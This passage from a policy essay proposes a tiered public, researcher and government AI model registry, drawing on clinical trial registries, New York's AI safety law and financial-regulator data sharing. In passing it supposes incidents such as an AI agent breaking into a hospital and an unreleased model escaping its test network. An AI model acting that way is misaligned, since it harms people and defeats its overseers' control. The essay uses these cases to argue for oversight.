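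| Summaries of results | 30 months after the trial ends in the EU | As soon as the sponsor submits them |
| Regulators' questions and the sponsor's answers | Never | Never |

Under this timetable, readers can work out when a document should appear, and sponsors can't negotiate delays. But the EMA also now publishes fewer types of documents. For trials submitted before the change, it publishes the structured data but withholds the documents, even those that were already public, until the sponsor makes certain later applications. Outsiders can now learn sooner what most sponsors plan to do, but they can't see what regulators asked those sponsors.

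The disclosure rules for early trials are a good model for AI. The public learns at the start that the trial exists, who is running it and whether it is recruiting, while the commercially sensitive protocol stays secret for years.

### The argument over a closed AI registry

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that developers confidentially tell the government about each large model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities. They contrasted this with the draft EU law of the time, which would have put details of such models in a public database. They thought it reasonable to protect some commercial details to encourage innovation. The model and its training data would stay with the developer, so someone who hacked the registry would get neither.

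McKernon and colleagues would start with a registry that only approved officials could read, except for a search page where anyone could check whether a developer had registered a particular model. They worry that details such as the location of a data centre, the names of people with access to a model, or a test showing how to get around its safeguards could help a thief or saboteur. They also fear that developers who can see their rivals' progress will rush to keep up and neglect safety.

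Their other reasons are about convenience. A closed registry would be quicker to set up because it would face less public scrutiny, fewer legal questions and less resistance from AI companies. That may be true, but less scrutiny mainly benefits the people running the registry.

Advocates of a public register reply that outsiders cannot check a closed one. Suppose Larkmoor filed eight of its nine results and the registry's staff never asked about the ninth. Only Larkmoor and the staff would know, and neither would have much reason to disclose it. Hadfield and her co-authors themselves argue that it is "not democratically legitimate" for only AI companies to have this information. A government office has a better claim to it, but can also make mistakes it would rather hide.

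Legislators could inspect a closed registry on the public's behalf, which would be manageable with a few dozen developers, but the legislators would first have to suspect a problem. When a British parliamentary committee pressed universities about missing trial results in 2019, it got its figures from a public tracker.

Outsiders can check compliance without most of the details that could help an attacker, so the arguments for openness and secrecy conflict less than they seem to. McKernon and colleagues describe a similar division in the EU's chemicals register, which publishes a substance's classification and labelling but keeps its full composition and manufacturing process secret.

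### What New York publishes and withholds

New York's law also makes some of the information public but keeps much of it secret. In the New York State Senate's published text, Section 1428 makes the list of registered developers public.

Section 1422 of the bill, as posted on the New York State Senate website, exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the public records law. (The bill cites section 1421 for the summaries, although the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error.) The exemption has no end date, so a journalist would have no right to an incident report even years after the developer had fixed the fault.

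The act has no such exemption for disclosure statements. Someone could therefore ask DIGIT for a developer's list of owners, though the records law has general exceptions that might apply.

From 2028, DIGIT's annual report must include anonymised and combined information about incidents. This may be hard to do well because there are so few developers. If the report described an AI agent breaking into a hospital, many readers would know from the news which company was involved, so DIGIT might leave out the details that make the case useful.

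Members of the public can also report incidents to DIGIT, which must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The registration portal is behind a login, and neither the law nor the state's announcement lists the companies that have registered, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

There is good reason to keep a new incident report secret, because it may describe a flaw that nobody has repaired, but there is less reason to withhold the report's date. Without dates, outsiders can't tell whether developers meet the 72-hour deadline or whether DIGIT acts when they miss it. DIGIT could probably publish the dates without a new law, because an exemption from the records law lets an agency refuse a request for information but doesn't normally forbid the agency from publishing it.

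### Three tiers of access

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues divide safety information by who should receive it. Only governments would learn how a developer builds its models and what it plans to train next. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards, but a developer would get these only if it contributed its own. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, since a method for making a model behave as intended can also be one of its abilities.

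Their scheme has no public tier. A registry could add one alongside a tier for vetted researchers and another for government alone. In the table below, each tier can also see everything in the columns to its left.

| Field group | Public | Vetted researchers | Government only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Registry number, names, developer, sellers, market status | Nothing more | Emergency contacts, cloud provider |
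| Published documents | System card, openness, names of outside testers | Outside testers' reports | Nothing more |
| Compute and data | Which legal thresholds the model passes | Types of training data | Exact compute |
| Evaluation plan | Each test's name; its conditions, limit and action unless hazardous | Limits and actions for hazardous tests | Full details of hazardous tests |
| Test results | Scores, unless hazardous | Scores on hazardous tests | Logs that an auditor has requested |
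| Safeguards | List for each version | How well they worked in tests | Weaknesses not yet repaired |
| Internal use | Date that extensive use began | What the model may do without approval | Risk assessments |
| Security | Nothing | Nothing | Security level, log retention |
| Incidents | Dates of the event, its discovery and the report; a short description after repair | Cause, after repair | Full report at once |
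| AI-run research | Yearly total for the industry | Each company's figures after a year | Each company's figures every quarter |
| Filing record | Due dates, filing dates, overdue status, date of every amendment | Nothing more | Nothing more |

The filing record should be public for every field, including those whose contents are secret. Suppose Larkmoor's second test measures whether Heron 1.1 could help someone make a dangerous virus. The public entry would show only that the test concerns biology, that Larkmoor filed the plan on 17 September 2027, and that the result was due on 1 December and arrived that day. An attacker would learn almost nothing. But if the entry showed "overdue by 40 days", anyone could ask Larkmoor why and ask the registry what it had done about it.

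Developers will be tempted to call too many tests hazardous, just as sponsors overused delays and redactions on CTIS. The registry should therefore publish a fixed list of hazardous subjects, such as biological weapons, and have its staff decide on anything else. Each decision to withhold information should expire after a year unless the staff renew it. This would let the staff correct earlier decisions, which the first CTIS rules did not provide for.

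Rivals can also learn from a public record that a new model exists. Larkmoor opened Heron's record in January 2027, more than four months before releasing the model. The registry could show only a number and the developer's name until release, but that would still reveal that Larkmoor was training something large. The disadvantage to Larkmoor is real but probably small, since rivals generally assume that a leading developer is working on its next model.

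For the middle tier, Kolt and colleagues would look for experts who can keep information secure, know a relevant field well and are good at spotting vulnerabilities. The registry should also admit people who are good at making comparisons patiently, because that was most of the Oxford team's work. Registry staff should choose the researchers without giving developers a veto, and the researchers should be free to publish compliance figures without anyone's approval.

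### How the WHO platform joins national registries

If several governments set up AI registries, people will need a way to search them together. WHO runs a platform that does this for clinical trials. To become one of WHO's "primary registries", a national registry must meet common standards for the content and quality of its records, public access and management. It keeps its own records and sends copies to WHO. Some registries send copies weekly, including ClinicalTrials.gov, which supplies data without being a primary registry. Others send them about once a month, so an entry on the platform can be several weeks out of date.

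WHO also issues a Universal Trial Number. Unlike a registry's own number, which identifies one record, it is meant to identify the trial itself, however many countries the trial runs in. Sponsors can get the number before registering anywhere and then quote it in every registry, but WHO can't force them to use it.

This arrangement makes trials from many countries searchable in one place, but the platform depends on the quality of the records it receives. A trial that runs in Germany and the United States may have a record in each country, and software can reliably join the two only if one includes the other's number or both include the universal number. Sponsors often leave such numbers out at first, as most did in the COVID-19 drug trials. A researcher who fails to match two records will count one trial as two, and may conclude that one of them never reported its results.

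Records of the same trial can also conflict. In 2018, Jessica Fleminger and Ben Goldacre compared 10,492 trials that appeared on both ClinicalTrials.gov and the EU's older register, and found different completion statuses for 16.2% of them. Usually the trial was listed as finished on the American register and as still running on the European one. This matters because a trial can't become overdue to report its results while it is listed as still running.

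Links to results are often missing too, because more than a quarter of the papers that Al-Durra and colleagues examined gave no registration number. Software can't match such a paper to its record by number, so the trial may look unreported even though its results are in a journal.

### One number and one filing for each model version

AI filings would be even harder to match than trial records, because governments register different things. Larkmoor's EU notification covers a model, its New York statement covers the company, and a Chinese filing would cover a service. The same version might appear as Heron 1.1 in one filing and Quill Assistant in another.

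Each version therefore needs one number that every registry uses. McKernon and colleagues propose a unique identifier for each registered model. The developer should get the number before first filing the version with any registry, and quote it in every later filing, system card and incident report. Registries should reject filings without the number, because making it voluntary would leave gaps.

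Two registries could compare digital fingerprints of a model's weights to help confirm that their records describe the same version, without either registry seeing the weights. The method works only for exact copies, because compressing the model would change the fingerprint.

Registries also need a shared core of fields, which could include the registry number, the developer, the version names, the parent model, the dates of release and withdrawal, the legal thresholds passed, and the list of planned tests with their filing status. Each government could add its own fields. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, with bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts sharing core priorities with approaches abroad. That should make a common form easier to negotiate, though governments may still define terms differently.

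Larkmoor could, for example, honestly report two different compute totals for Heron, because the EU and New York may treat synthetic training data differently. The shared record should show both totals, each with its counting rule, so that readers don't mistake the difference for an error.

To prevent other disagreements, the developer should file the core fields once, in a home registry, and the other registries should copy them automatically. If Larkmoor withdrew Heron, it would change one entry and every registry would show the same status. Updates should arrive within minutes, because an official dealing with a break-in can't wait for a monthly transfer.

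American states have taken a small step in this direction. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois can each accept compliance with a federal standard in place of some of their own rules. A state agency first decides that the federal standard is at least equivalent. The developer then declares that it will follow that standard, and breaking it counts as breaking state law. This arrangement covers only incident reports in California and New York, but also covers safety frameworks and audits in Illinois.

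These clauses depend on a federal standard, and Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law. They also don't let New York accept a report that a developer has filed in California. Legislators could fix that by allowing each agency to recognise equivalent state rules as well as federal ones. The stricter deadline would still have to apply, or a developer could use California's 15-day deadline to avoid New York's 72-hour one.

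### Sharing state reports through a financial system

In September 2026, Narayan proposed in Lawfare that states share confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulation, without new legislation. The most likely candidate is the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS), which state regulators use to license mortgage lenders and other financial companies.

The idea is attractive because DIGIT belongs to New York's Department of Financial Services, and a state law, available on FindLaw, already authorises the head of that department to make NMLS sharing agreements for mortgage regulation. NMLS also already has one filing that serves many states, the MSB Call Report. According to NMLS's *MSB Call Report Information Sharing*, the data that companies submit in this report are confidential but available to all state regulators, and the public sees only combined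 figures.

New York's AI law lets DIGIT send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, and the copies remain exempt from New York's records law. But an agency in another state has to follow its own state's records law, so New York's exemption may not protect a report after it arrives.

Federal law solves this problem for financial information. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* section preserves the legal protection of material that officials share through NMLS, and it overrides state records laws that offer weaker protection. However, it covers only sharing with officials who oversee "mortgage or financial services". California's AI incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services (KPMG, 2026), which is not a financial regulator, so the federal protection probably wouldn't cover the sharing that matters most, between New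 York and California.

NMLS might also let too many people see the reports. New York requires DIGIT to limit internal-use reports to staff authorised to know the information, but in the NMLS example, every state regulator can see each filing. Bank examiners in other states could then read how an unreleased model escaped its test network, which they don't need to know.

Narayan's proposal would work best if states began with the least sensitive material, such as disclosure statements and filing dates. Before they add incident reports, Congress should extend the federal protection to AI offices. Congress widened the provision in 2015, adding financial services to what had been a rule about mortgages. Another extension would give states a secure channel between regulators, but outsiders would still depend on the public tier.

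### An international register without full agreement

China and the United States are unlikely to exchange test results for their strongest models, because each would worry that the other could use the results to copy or attack a model. American policy is also unclear. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, points out that the administration has not published its framework, and that outsiders do not know whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

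WHO's platform includes both Chinese and American trials, but this is only a partly encouraging precedent for an international AI registry. Both countries' trial registries already publish most of the information they send to WHO, while the most useful information about AI models is secret. An international AI registry would have to start with what each country is willing to make public.

That could still be enough for a useful index. Chinese companies already display their filing numbers on their websites or apps, and New York must publish its list of developers. The index would give each model version a common number and link it to any national filing, the developer, the release date and the office responsible for it. If a country withheld a field, the index should mark it as withheld, because a reader might otherwise take a blank to mean that the developer had done no tests.

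Both governments would need to tolerate the host organisation, which should store no secrets so that neither government has to trust its security. The host would also need an emergency contact in each country. If a Chinese official discovered that an American model was attacking a hospital in Shanghai, they could use the index to find the exact version and the American office to call. McKernon and colleagues similarly expect registries to help countries share information quickly and respond together in an extreme event.

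For more sensitive information, governments could borrow Kolt and colleagues' rule of reciprocity, under which a country would receive other countries' incident summaries only if it supplied its own. The EU, Britain and some American states might begin without China, and other governments could join one field at a time. Reciprocity gives countries a reason to file, but not necessarily to file honestly. A government could submit trivial incidents to gain access to serious ones.

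The index also couldn't show how many models a country had, because a government could leave out military models and nobody could detect the omission from the index alone. The index would therefore be a poor basis for a treaty limiting AI development. Such a treaty would need inspections or some other way to find undeclared training runs.
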